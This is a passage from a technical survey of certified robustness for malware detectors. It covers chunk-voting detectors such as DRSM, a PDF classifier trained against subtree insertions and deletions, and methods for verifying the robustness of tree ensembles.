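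Because DRSM fixes the input at 2 MB, the chunk boundaries do not move when bytes are appended to a file. If it divided each file's own length by n instead, appending n bytes would move every boundary, and any vote could change. The limit also means that a certificate for a larger file covers only its first 2 MB.

Saha and colleagues tested DRSM on files collected in August 2022. The benign files came mostly from free download sites and the malicious files from a public repository. The table gives certified accuracy for three patch sizes. The first column uses the largest patch that fits in one window, and a patch of that size can touch at most two windows. The other two columns each use a fixed patch size in bytes for every detector, with Δ calculated from the window length.

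| Windows | Window length | Certified accuracy, patch of one window | Patch of 240,000 bytes | Patch of 500,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KiB | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KiB | 40.9% | 40.9% | 18.9% |
| 12 | 171 KiB | 46.2% | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| 16 | 128 KiB | 49.2% | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| 20 | 102 KiB | 52.7% | 38.8% | 21.8% |
| 24 | 85 KiB | 54.0% | 45.1% | 21.3% |

The patch in the third column shrinks as the number of windows grows, so the models are not compared on patches of the same size. Saha and colleagues conclude from figures like these that more windows give higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy. At a fixed patch size of 240,000 bytes, however, DRSM-8 does better than the versions with 12, 16 and 20 windows, and at 500,000 bytes DRSM-12 does best. Their text also gives a range of 37 to 64 per cent for a 200-kilobyte patch, but their detailed results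 give 12 to 47 per cent.

These certified accuracies are far below the clean accuracies, which range from 90 to 98 per cent. File size probably explains much of the gap. The smallest useful certificate requires a lead of four votes, and DRSM leaves out windows that contain only padding. A malicious file must therefore extend into at least four windows, so it must be larger than 768 KiB for DRSM-8 or 256 KiB for DRSM-24. A smaller file cannot be certified, however obviously malicious it is. DRSM-4 has only four windows, so it can certify a malicious file only if the vote is unanimous, and it can never certify a benign file, which would need a lead of five. Its certified accuracy of 12.2 per cent therefore comes entirely from malware.

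### Fixed-size chunks

Small chunks of fixed length give small files more votes. *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) introduced such a scheme for overwritten and appended content. The 2024 paper by Gibert and colleagues extended it to content inserted within the file and tested chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes with three networks, including MalConv. One base classifier classifies every chunk of a file. It is trained on one chunk from a random position in each file, labelled as the file is. It is less accurate on a single chunk than the detector is on a whole file, because the vote cancels many of the errors.

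Their data came from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. They kept files of up to 1 MB, about 39,000 benign and 38,000 malicious, and trained on older files and tested on newer ones. The following certified accuracies are for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, and edits are measured as a share of the original file's length.

| Overwritten share | Certified accuracy | Inserted share | Certified accuracy |
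|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.77% | 10% | 94.94% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 20% | 93.68% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 40% | 88.49% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 60% | 81.78% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 80% | 65.08% |
| 45% | 40.26% | 90% | 43.06% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The patch and insertion results in each row are close because overwriting a chunk can shift the vote margin by two, while inserting a chunk can shift it by only one. For example, certified accuracy is 85.57 per cent for an insertion of 50 per cent, close to the figure for a patch of 25 per cent. The last row shows zeros because a patch that covers half the file, or an insertion as long as the file, can overturn even a unanimous vote on the original.

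The votes were one-sided for the roughly 40 per cent of test files that were certified against a 45 per cent patch. Such a certificate requires a lead of about 90 per cent of the chunks, so at least 95 per cent of them must vote for the correct class.

Smaller chunks generally give larger certificates because the extra chunk allowed for partial overlap is a smaller share of the vote. For example, a malicious file of 10,000 bytes whose chunks all vote malicious has three votes with 4,096-byte chunks. Even a two-byte patch could touch two chunks, which requires a lead of four votes, so no patch certificate is possible. With 512-byte chunks, the file has 20 votes and the certificate covers a patch of 4,608 bytes, or 46 per cent of the file.

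The effect of chunk length was less regular in the experiments. MalConv's certified accuracy against a 45 per cent patch was 40.26 per cent with 512-byte chunks, 31.73 per cent with either 1,024 or 2,048 bytes, and 25.34 per cent with 4,096. For MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv that uses more context, 1,024-byte chunks gave the highest certified accuracy, 42.37 per cent. Chunk length also affects the base classifier's accuracy, and a loss there can outweigh the gain from extra votes.

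These figures aren't comparable with DRSM's, although they look much better. They give patch size as a percentage of the file, whereas DRSM's patches have the same length for every file. A 10 per cent patch is 5,000 bytes in a 50,000-byte program and 100,000 bytes in a 1 MB program. The size of an attacker's payload doesn't depend on the size of the file. A block of 300,000 bytes is 30 per cent of a 1 MB program but three times the length of a 100,000-byte program, which therefore cannot have a certificate against it. The guarantee is strong for fixed-size payloads much smaller than most files. Gibert and colleagues certified 95.4 per cent of 500 malicious files against a total of 10,000 bytes placed in slack space and at the end of the file.

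### Insertions within the file

Inserting a block between the headers and the first section shifts every later byte. Unless the block's length is a multiple of z, this changes the contents of all the later chunks, so the argument used for appended content no longer holds.

Gibert and colleagues keep an inserted section from changing the chunks after it by padding a copy of the file before they classify it. They add zeros after the headers and after each section so that each fills a whole number of chunks. With 512-byte chunks, a section of 1,300 bytes gets 236 zeros and fills exactly three. An inserted section then has its own chunks, and the sections after it still start on a chunk boundary, so the votes from their chunks stay the same. The condition for appended content therefore also covers insertions.

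DRSM has no such step. Saha and colleagues first counted an attack that lengthens the header as within their threat model, because the new bytes form one block, but later described it as only partly covered. The added bytes shift the rest of the program across the window boundaries, so the certificate doesn't apply. In their tests, this attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time against DRSM-8, the highest rate of the nine attacks they tried on it.

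Padding works only when bytes are inserted at certain positions. The proof by Gibert and colleagues assumes that the attacker puts the payload at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or in the overlay. Bytes inserted in the middle of a section shift everything after them until the next section starts. If the code section in the example file spans 1,000 chunks, an insertion near its start could flip all 1,000 votes and reduce the lead by 2,000, more than the 1,752 available. Such an edit is harder to make, because code refers to addresses that would move, but the certificate does not rule it out.

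The proof also assumes that the two files differ only in the payload. This isn't quite true when the payload is a new section, because adding one also requires an entry in the section table. The altered header bytes lie in separate chunks, whose votes may also change. If the headers fill two chunks, the detector should require four more votes, which makes little difference for a file with 2,048 chunks but a large one for a file with 20.

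A more serious difficulty is that the section table determines where the padding goes, and the attacker can edit the table. Different programs can interpret PE headers differently, and one attack that Saha and colleagues tested exploits this. If the padding routine and the Windows loader read an entry differently, changing a few header bytes might move the chunk boundaries through a long stretch of the file while the program still ran. The edited file would then violate the theorem's assumptions, so the guarantee would not cover it. This argument rests on the structure of the proof, and the attacks that Gibert and colleagues ran do not test it.

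Splitting the file at fixed intervals, without using the table, would avoid the problem. With 512-byte chunks, this would often need no padding, because the format's alignment rule already places sections at multiples of 512 bytes in many programs.

Other versions of chunk voting don't use a fixed grid. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert Llauradó, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) place chunks at random or one after another, and present the result as a practical defence rather than a certified one. Ponte and colleagues implement these two versions with a chunk length that is a share of the file length, such as 10 per cent. Adding content then changes the length of every chunk, so counting the chunks that the new bytes touch no longer gives a guarantee.

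### Changing the majority rule

Even with perfect alignment, a majority vote fails if the attacker can add enough benign-looking content. Ponte and colleagues identify this as a likely weakness of the smoothed detectors in their 2026 comparison, where some attacks injected megabytes taken from legitimate programs. An attacker could also start with a large benign program and hide a small malicious part in it. Such a file might receive 1,900 benign votes and 148 malicious ones, so the detector would wrongly classify it as benign, with a large certified radius.

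Lowering the threshold would strengthen the guarantee, as it does for RS-Del. If the detector flagged a file whenever at least a quarter of its chunks voted malicious, the example file, with 1,900 malicious votes, would stay flagged until the total exceeded 7,600 chunks. The attacker would have to insert more than 5,552 chunks, or about 2.8 million bytes, to evade detection. The limit for a single patch would rise from 448,000 to about 710,000 bytes.

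Saha et al. and Gibert et al. report certified accuracy only for majority voting. Ponte et al. tuned most of the other detectors to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but kept the majority rule for these because they were concerned that changing the output might interfere with the certificates. A different threshold would not interfere, as long as the certificate and the verdict both use it. But lowering the threshold to a quarter of the votes, for example, would flag every benign program in which a quarter of the chunks resemble malware, and a base classifier that reads only 512 bytes at a time will often mistake benign chunks for malware.

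## How is a PDF classifier trained to resist inserted and deleted subtrees?

RS-Del and the chunk-voting detectors get their certificates from votes over many copies or pieces of a file. Chen and colleagues' PDF classifier (USENIX Security 2020) uses a single neural network without voting. They specify every change an edit could make to the network's input, compute a lower bound on the file's resulting maliciousness score, and train the network to keep that bound on the malicious side. This works only if even a very large edit can change the input only within known bounds.

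### A list of paths

Hidost's features meet this condition. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, found that the structure of a PDF is often enough to identify malware, without analyzing the script inside. Paths such as /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when the document opens, are typical of malicious files. These files tend to be kept small and leave out metadata, so paths such as /Metadata are more typical of benign files.

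Šrndić and Laskov's program reads the entries of each dictionary in a fixed order, so the same structure always produces the same paths. They compared recording how often a path occurs, what share of the file's paths it makes up, and whether it occurs at all. The yes-or-no version detected malware slightly better than the other two.

Using yes-or-no features also makes proofs possible. PDFrate, another PDF detector, uses 202 features, many of which are counts. Inserting pages from a benign document can raise the page count to the largest value an integer can hold, and other counts rise with it. This makes the range of possible inputs too wide to prove a useful limit on the score. With yes-or-no features, once the paths of a typical page are present, adding more pages of the same kind doesn't change the features. In Chen and colleagues' data, anything inserted under /Root/Pages can change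 at most 1,195 features, each from 0 to 1.

Their network takes 3,514 features, one for each distinct path in the training files. They used the compact setting of the Hidost software, which presumably applies the path-merging rules that Šrndić and Laskov (2016) describe in *Hidost*. For example, the rules turn both /Pages/Kids/Resources and /Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources into /Pages/Resources, because page trees can have any number of levels. Merging also leaves an attacker fewer places to hide content at a path outside the detector's feature set.

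All the paths in one subtree start with the same name, so they are next to each other in a sorted list. Each of the 42 possible subtrees directly under the root therefore occupies one unbroken range of features, and the start and end of that range are enough to describe any edit inside the subtree.

### Subtree distance and the five properties

The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ between them, however large the differences are. The paper's formula doesn't match this description because it subtracts only the original file's subtrees, so a deletion would count as a distance of zero.

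Filling /Root/Metadata changes at most 4 features and filling /Root/Pages changes up to 1,195, but both edits have a subtree distance of 1. In a real example from the slides for Chen and colleagues' talk, a malicious PDF evaded Gmail's scanner after 12,188 objects were inserted under /Root/Pages, which is also a subtree distance of 1.

The five robustness properties, labelled A to E, each require the classifier to keep detecting a malicious PDF after any edit of one kind. They don't cover benign PDFs.

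| Property | Edits covered | Boxes to check for 3,416 malicious test files |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deleting anything within one subtree | 15,672 |
| B | Inserting anything within one subtree | 143,472 |
| C | Deleting anything within two subtrees | 33,711 |
| D | Inserting anything within 41 of the 42 subtrees | 143,472 |
| E | Inserting anything anywhere | 3,416 |

A box gives each of the 3,514 features a lower and an upper limit. Boxes are needed because property B covers up to 2^1195 inputs for the /Root/Pages subtree alone, which has 1,195 features that can each be 0 or 1. A single box contains all of these inputs by letting the features under /Root/Pages that the file lacks take any value from 0 to 1, while all other features keep their values. For a deletion, the features present in the subtree may take any value from 0 to 1, and the rest stay fixed. The box therefore includes partial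 deletions, such as removing one entry of /Root/Metadata and keeping another.

Property B needs one box per subtree for each file, or 3,416 × 42 = 143,472 boxes for the test files. Property D needs the same number, because there are 42 ways to choose the one subtree that the attacker leaves unchanged. Properties A and C, which cover deletion, need far fewer because an attacker can delete only subtrees that the file already has. A file with three subtrees under its root needs three boxes for A and three for C, one for each pair of subtrees. The total for A implies that the average malicious test file has between four and five of the 42 subtrees.

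The boxes also contain inputs that no PDF could produce, such as one where a path is present but its parent is missing, or one where a feature equals one half. These inputs make certificates harder to obtain.

Chen and colleagues prefer small distances to limit false alarms. The box for property E contains the features of every benign PDF that has all the malicious file's paths and some others. A network that satisfies the property for that file must also flag those benign PDFs.

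### Computing a limit on the score

The network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The simplest way to bound the score is to work out the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn, as if the neurons varied independently.

A small invented network shows why this is too crude. Let the features a and b range from 0 to 1, let a positive score mean "malicious", and let

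h1 = ReLU(2 − a − b)

h2 = ReLU(1 − a)

score = 0.5 + h1 − h2.

Bounded separately, h1 ranges from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1. These ranges give a lower bound on the score of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so there is no certificate. No input can reach this bound, because h1 is 0 only when a and b are both 1, and h2 is 1 only when a is 0.

Symbolic interval analysis avoids this mistake by keeping each neuron as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, developed it for checking the safety of neural networks. In the example, neither sum can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and the score is

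0.5 + (2 − a − b) − (1 − a) = 1.5 − b.

The two a's cancel, and the lowest score is 0.5, so every input in the box is classified as malicious. In Wang and colleagues' five-neuron example, tracking shared inputs narrows the output range from 0–22 to 6–16.

The difficulty lies with neurons whose sum, z, can be negative or positive within the box, because no single straight-line formula then describes the ReLU. Suppose z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The original method dropped the formula at this point and used the plain range from 0 to u. Chen and colleagues use a refinement by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, which encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

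u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

If z ranges from −1 to 1, the lines are z/2 and (z + 1)/2. Both lines are still formulas in the inputs, so shared terms can cancel in later layers. On average, the refinement removed about 60 per cent more of the excess range than the original method did. Some slack remains because most of the ReLU lies strictly between the lines.

For each box, the calculation gives a proven lower bound on the malicious score minus the benign score. A file is certified for property B only if this bound is positive for all 42 of its boxes.

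### Training with the limit

An ordinary network rarely passes this test for insertions, so Chen and colleagues build the limit into the training. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Here the loss for a file x with the correct label y is

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x′)), taken over all x′ in D(x),

where D(x) is the set of inputs that the property allows. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unedited file, and the second is the loss under the worst edit. They have equal weight, because earlier work had found that training for the worst case alone lowers clean accuracy.

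Computing the exact worst-case loss would take too long, so symbolic interval analysis provides an upper bound on it. A small bound guarantees a small worst-case loss. The bound is a function of the network's weights, so standard training can reduce it step by step, as it does the ordinary loss. This produces a network whose resistance to the edits can be proved with the same analysis.

The usual alternative, adversarial retraining, tries particular edits, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. Chen and colleagues retrained networks on files with one or two whole subtrees deleted, or with one or 41 whole subtrees inserted. These files are corners of the boxes, so a network that does well on them may still be evaded by an edit that inserts or deletes only part of a subtree.

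A network can also learn several properties at once. Training for the Robust A+B model alternates among batches for ordinary accuracy, the insertion property and the deletion property. Each batch has 50 files, and training makes 20 passes through the data.

### The certified results

The files came from Contagio, a public malware collection, with about 13,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on the malicious test files. Each model is named after the properties used in its training.

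| Model | A: delete in 1 | B: insert in 1 | C: delete in 2 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert in 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble A+B | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust B | 46.43 | 99.77 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust C | 99.94 | 0 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 |
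| Robust D | 18.00 | 92.21 | 9.84 | 99.91 | 99.91 |
| Robust E | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Robust A+B | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

The software that edits PDF trees could parse only 3,416 of the 3,448 malicious test files, and the certified accuracies exclude the other 32. Counting those as failures would lower each figure by at most one percentage point.

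The ordinary network resists most deletions without special training, but it has no certificates for insertions. Loose bounds aren't the only reason. Chen and colleagues ran a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the feature with the most influence on the score, and kept it within the limits of each property. Within property B, the attack reduced the network's accuracy on malware to zero. However, it changes features rather than files, so some of its successes may not correspond to working PDFs.

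The adversarially retrained network had 84.6 per cent accuracy under attack within property B, but its certified accuracy is zero. The true worst-case accuracy is somewhere between the two, and there are signs that the attack is weak. The same network scored 87.3 per cent within property D and 94.7 per cent within E, although both properties allow every edit that B allows. The attack succeeded less often when it had more freedom, so it clearly missed some evasions.

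Robust A+B has a clean accuracy of 99.74 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.56 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent for the ordinary network. The paper's headline figure of 92.27 per cent is the average of its certified accuracies on A, B and C. Although the network was not trained on C, its resistance to one deletion carried over to two. Its resistance to insertions did not carry over to D or E. It has no certificates for either, and the gradient attack within those properties evaded it every time. The paper's conclusion gives 99.68 and 85.28 per cent as the results for "insertion and deletion", but both are deletion results, and the insertion figure is 91.86 per cent.

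Ensemble A+B works more like the voting detectors. It deletes each subtree in turn and flags the file if the base classifier flags any of the resulting versions. When an attacker adds a new subtree, one of these versions is the original file, so the ensemble flags the modified file if the base classifier flagged the original. The figure of 99.97 per cent for property B is the share of malicious test files that the ensemble detects. This figure is probably too high, because an attacker can also add content to an existing subtree. Deleting that subtree removes its original content as well, so the argument then holds only if the base classifier flags the original file without that subtree.

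Monotonic classifiers, which guarantee that added features never lower the score, reach about 99 per cent on all three insertion properties but less than 9 per cent on property A.

### Why training for one property can destroy another

Robust B withstands deletions less well than the ordinary network. The ordinary network has a certified accuracy of 90.25 per cent on property A, so its true worst-case accuracy is at least that high. Robust B's accuracy under the gradient attack within A is 50.06 per cent, so its true worst-case accuracy is no higher than that. Loose bounds therefore cannot explain the difference.

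Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to a general conflict between training tasks. A more specific reason may lie in the features. Suppose a classifier has only two features, s for a script that runs when the file is opened and m for metadata. A malicious file has s = 1 and m = 0, and a benign file has s = 0 and m = 1. The three scores below all classify both files correctly, with a positive score meaning "malicious". The table shows the malicious file's score after an edit.

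| Score | Metadata inserted | Script deleted | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| s − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 − m | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 + s − m | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Training against insertions favours the first score, which relies entirely on the script and gives no weight to signs that a file is benign, so one deletion removes all the evidence. Training against deletions favours the second score, which counts missing metadata as suspicious, so adding metadata defeats it. The third score combines both kinds of evidence and resists either an insertion or a deletion, as Robust A+B does for most files.

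No score in the table can resist both edits together, because they turn the malicious file into the benign one. More generally, certificates for A and B don't cover an edit that deletes from one subtree and inserts into another. Chen and colleagues leave out a separate property for replacements because many are combinations of insertions and deletions, but separate certificates for the two parts don't cover the combination.

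The conflict also appears when the insertion requirement is stricter. Robust A+B+E gains certificates for D and E on about 89 per cent of the files, but its certified accuracy on C is 58.58 per cent, compared with 85.28 per cent for Robust A+B.

### A weaker attacker and a worse result

Robust D has a certified accuracy of 99.91 per cent on property D but only 92.21 per cent on property B. The gap of 7.7 points comes from looseness in the verifier. Property D allows insertions in up to 41 subtrees, so it includes every edit that B allows in a single subtree, and the true worst-case accuracy on B must be at least 99.91 per cent. Consistent with this, the gradient attack within B left 99.94 per cent of the files correctly classified.

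Plain intervals would not produce such a gap, because a smaller box always gives an output range inside that of the larger box. The two parallel lines around a ReLU behave differently, since their slope depends on l and u. Take an invented score of

0.05 + ReLU(z) − z/2,

which is never below 0.05. If z ranges from −1 to 1, the lower line is z/2. It cancels the last term exactly, and the proven minimum is 0.05. If z ranges only from −0.5 to 1, the lower line becomes 2z/3. A term of z/6 is left over, and at z = −0.5 it pulls the proven minimum down to about −0.03. The larger set of inputs gets a certificate and the smaller one doesn't.

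Training probably widened the gap. It adjusted Robust D's weights to keep the limits tight on the boxes for property D and did not use the boxes for property B.

Any file certified for D or E can also be counted as certified for B, with no extra work. This raises Robust D's certified accuracy on B to at least 99.91 per cent and Robust E's from 91.86 to at least 99.21 per cent. Robust A+B has no certificates for D or E, so its figure stays at 91.86 per cent. Its accuracy under the gradient attack within B was 99.97 per cent, so its true robust accuracy on B could be anywhere between 91.86 and 99.97 per cent.

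### Later PDF classifiers

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) moved from certificates for individual files to properties that hold for every input. *CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) used randomized smoothing for PDFs.

Two other recent PDF detectors rely on attack tests and have no certificates. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that robust training can't make up for weak features, and that Hidost's features carry too little meaning because they record only whether each path is present. Its detector represents a PDF as a graph of objects connected by references, uses a language model to turn each object into a list of numbers, and classifies the whole graph. It caught every file produced by the strongest attack tested. *VAPD* describes a detector that learns to reconstruct benign PDFs and flags files it reconstructs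 badly.

Chen and colleagues' proof would be hard to transfer to a graph-based detector. In their feature list, an inserted object can change only one known range of yes-or-no values. In a graph, a new object can affect the numbers computed for every object connected to it, so the possible changes no longer fit into a few small boxes.

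## How can the robustness of a tree ensemble be verified?

Chen and colleagues certified their PDF classifier, a neural network, by bounding its score. But many detectors that use extracted features are tree ensembles, including the one that came first in Ponte and colleagues' comparison. Tree ensembles need other methods because their scores change in jumps.

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step and ends at a leaf that holds a score. The ensemble adds up the scores from all its trees and, in the simplest case, flags the file if the total is positive. A small change to the features usually leaves every tree at the same leaf, so the score has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks therefore can't use the slope to choose a direction, and the straight-line bounds used for neural networks don't apply. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, like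 the boxes that describe edits to a PDF. Because the number of combinations of boxes is finite, searching through them can in principle determine whether a file has a certificate.

Most of this work measures edits by how much the feature values change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature, L1 is the sum of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of features that change.

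### Single trees and single splits

For one tree, a verifier computes the distance from the file's features to the box of feature values that lead to each leaf with the wrong verdict. The smallest of these distances is the exact distance to the nearest evasion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

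Ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split, are also easy. Take an invented detector with two features and three stumps:

| Stump | Split | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 < 5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | x2 < 10 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | x1 < 8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

A file with x1 = 6 and x2 = 12 scores 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the detector flags it. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 1, x1 stays between 5 and 7 and x2 between 11 and 13. Neither feature can cross a threshold, so the score stays at 0.9.

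If the limit is 2, x1 can range from 4 to 8 and x2 from 10 to 14. Stumps 1 and 3 both use x1, so the verifier adds them together first. Their sum is −0.6 when x1 is below 5, 0.4 from 5 up to 8, and 0.9 from 8 upwards. The lowest sum the attacker can reach is −0.6. Stump 2 still gives 0.5, because x2 can't fall below 10. The lowest possible score is −0.1, so the attacker can evade the detector.

This calculation covers every input in the range because each feature contributes separately to the score, and under L∞ the value chosen for one feature doesn't restrict the others. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) prove in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that it gives the exact minimum for T stumps in time proportional to T log T.

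Other distances can be harder, as *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows. L0 is still easy, because the verifier can work out how far each feature alone can lower the score and assume that the attacker changes the most damaging ones. In the example, x1 can lower the score by 1.0 and x2 by 0.8, so changing x1 alone is enough. Under L1 or L2, however, all the features share one budget, and they differ in how much of it they use and how far they lower the score. Choosing the best combination is a knapsack problem, like finding the worst case in AdaptDel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that exact verification under these distances is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

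### What makes deeper trees hard

A deeper tree checks several features on the way to a leaf, so the features no longer contribute separately. Changing a feature to reach a useful leaf in one tree may make a useful leaf in another tree unreachable. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have about 4 × 10^180 combinations of leaves, many of which no input can reach because they require conflicting feature values.

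*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a positive score is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c". For m clauses, it builds m trees, each only three splits deep. Each tree gives +1 if its clause is true and −m if it is false. A single false clause outweighs all the true ones, so the total is positive only if every clause is true. A method that could always decide quickly whether such an ensemble ever gives a positive score could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

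The proof concerns the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be easier.

### Exact answers from an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest evasion with a mixed integer linear program. This is a standard type of optimisation problem in which all the formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each distinct split gets a variable p, which is 1 if the split's condition is true and 0 if it is false. For the three stumps and the L1 distance, the program is:

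minimise p1 + 2·p2 + 2·(1 − p3)

subject to p1 ≤ p3

and 1.4 − p1 − 0.8·p2 − 0.5·p3 ≤ 0.

The first line measures the size of the attacker's change. Moving x1 from 6 to below 5 adds 1, moving x2 below 10 adds 2, and moving x1 up to 8 adds 2. The second line keeps the splits consistent, since a number below 5 is also below 8. The third requires a score that the detector doesn't flag. The minimum is 1, at p1 = 1, p2 = 0 and p3 = 1, so the attacker has to lower x1 by just over 1.

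Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The leaf variables of one tree must add up to 1, and at every split below the root they must satisfy

(sum of leaves on the "true" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of leaves on the "false" side).

At the root, both inequalities become equalities. Together these constraints allow only the leaf that the splits lead to. The ensemble's score is then the sum of the leaf scores, each multiplied by its variable.

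The minimum is the exact distance to the nearest evasion, so the verdict is certified for every smaller edit. The solution is itself an evading input, so researchers have also used the program to attack PDF classifiers. Further constraints can exclude feature values that no real file could have. For example, a single equation can require that exactly one of several yes-or-no features be 1. In a PDF, an inequality could rule out a path that is present without its parent.

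Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest had error rates of 0.25 and 0.20 per cent, yet they were the easiest to evade of the seven models compared, under all four distances. When the researchers trained a boosted ensemble on evading images to make it more robust, the solver no longer finished, even after a day on a six-core machine. The distances reported for this ensemble come from the best evasions found within an hour, so they are upper limits on the smallest change that evades it and don't certify its robustness.

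### Cliques and layered bounds

Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave up some exactness for speed. They build a graph with a node for each leaf that the attacker can reach, and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a point. A set of leaves, one from each tree, can therefore occur together exactly when every pair is connected, which makes the set a clique. Verification then means finding the clique with the lowest total score.

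Listing all the cliques can take exponential time, so the method starts with a crude bound and improves it in layers. This bound adds up the lowest reachable score of each tree, as if the attacker could reach all of them at once. Andriushchenko and Hein use the same bound for deeper trees.

Suppose a malicious file has x1 = 11 and the attacker can change x1 by at most 2. Tree 1 gives −1 if x1 is at most 10, and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 gives −1 if x1 is above 12, and +1 otherwise. Tree 3 always gives +1. The crude bound is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which doesn't certify the file. The next layer merges trees 1 and 2 and lists the pairs of leaves that overlap. No number is both at most 10 and above 12, so the two −1 leaves don't overlap, and the lowest sum for the two trees is 0. Adding tree 3 raises the bound to +1, which proves that the verdict can't change.

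Each merged pair of leaves is itself a box, so the procedure can merge these boxes in the same way. Once it has merged all the trees, the bound is exact. If it stops earlier, the bound is still valid but may be too low. The table shows results for ordinary boosted ensembles under L∞.

| Dataset | Integer program, time per input | Layered bound, time per input | Proven radius as a share of the exact one |
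|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 86% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 23 s | 0.59 s | 81% |
| Web spam | 47 s | 0.40 s | 66% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

The HIGGS percentage is approximate because the integer program was so slow that Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, compared with 500 for the layered method. A simpler shortcut lets the program's integer variables take fractional values. On HIGGS, it took 50 minutes per input and proved a radius only an eighth as large as the exact one.

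The layered method works for any box of inputs, so in principle it could check a tree ensemble for the insertion and deletion properties of Chen and colleagues' PDF classifier, if the ensemble were trained on the same features.

Later work has extended the methods and the questions. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the clique graph for questions other than robustness. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks models of ground movement against physical rules. It cites a framework that combines integer programming with a logic solver to handle ensembles of 800 trees. That framework tests sensitivity, which is whether changing a few chosen features can ever alter the output. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) also studies sensitivity, and *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) looks for small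 regions where the output jumps back and forth.

Model size is still the main obstacle to verifying tree ensembles. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees.

### Ensembles built to be easy to verify

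Another approach is to train only ensembles that a verifier can handle. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) does this by keeping the thresholds of different trees far apart. If the attacker can change a feature by at most k, the thresholds that different trees use for that feature must be more than 2k apart. The paper calls such an ensemble large-spread.

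In the three-tree example, k is 2 and the attacks on trees 1 and 2 conflict because the thresholds 10 and 12 are too close together. If the thresholds were more than 4 apart, the attacker could push x1 across a threshold in only one of the trees. In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees therefore use different features and never conflict. When the trees decide by majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest change that successfully attacks each tree, sorts these changes by size and checks whether enough of them to win the vote fit together within the attacker's limit. For N nodes and m trees, this takes time proportional to N + m log m.

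The training method starts with an ordinary random forest, selects trees that conflict little and shifts thresholds that are too close together. CARVE, the verifier for the resulting ensembles, checked a whole test set of digit images in 129 seconds for an ensemble of 101 trees. SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and failed on 190 images.

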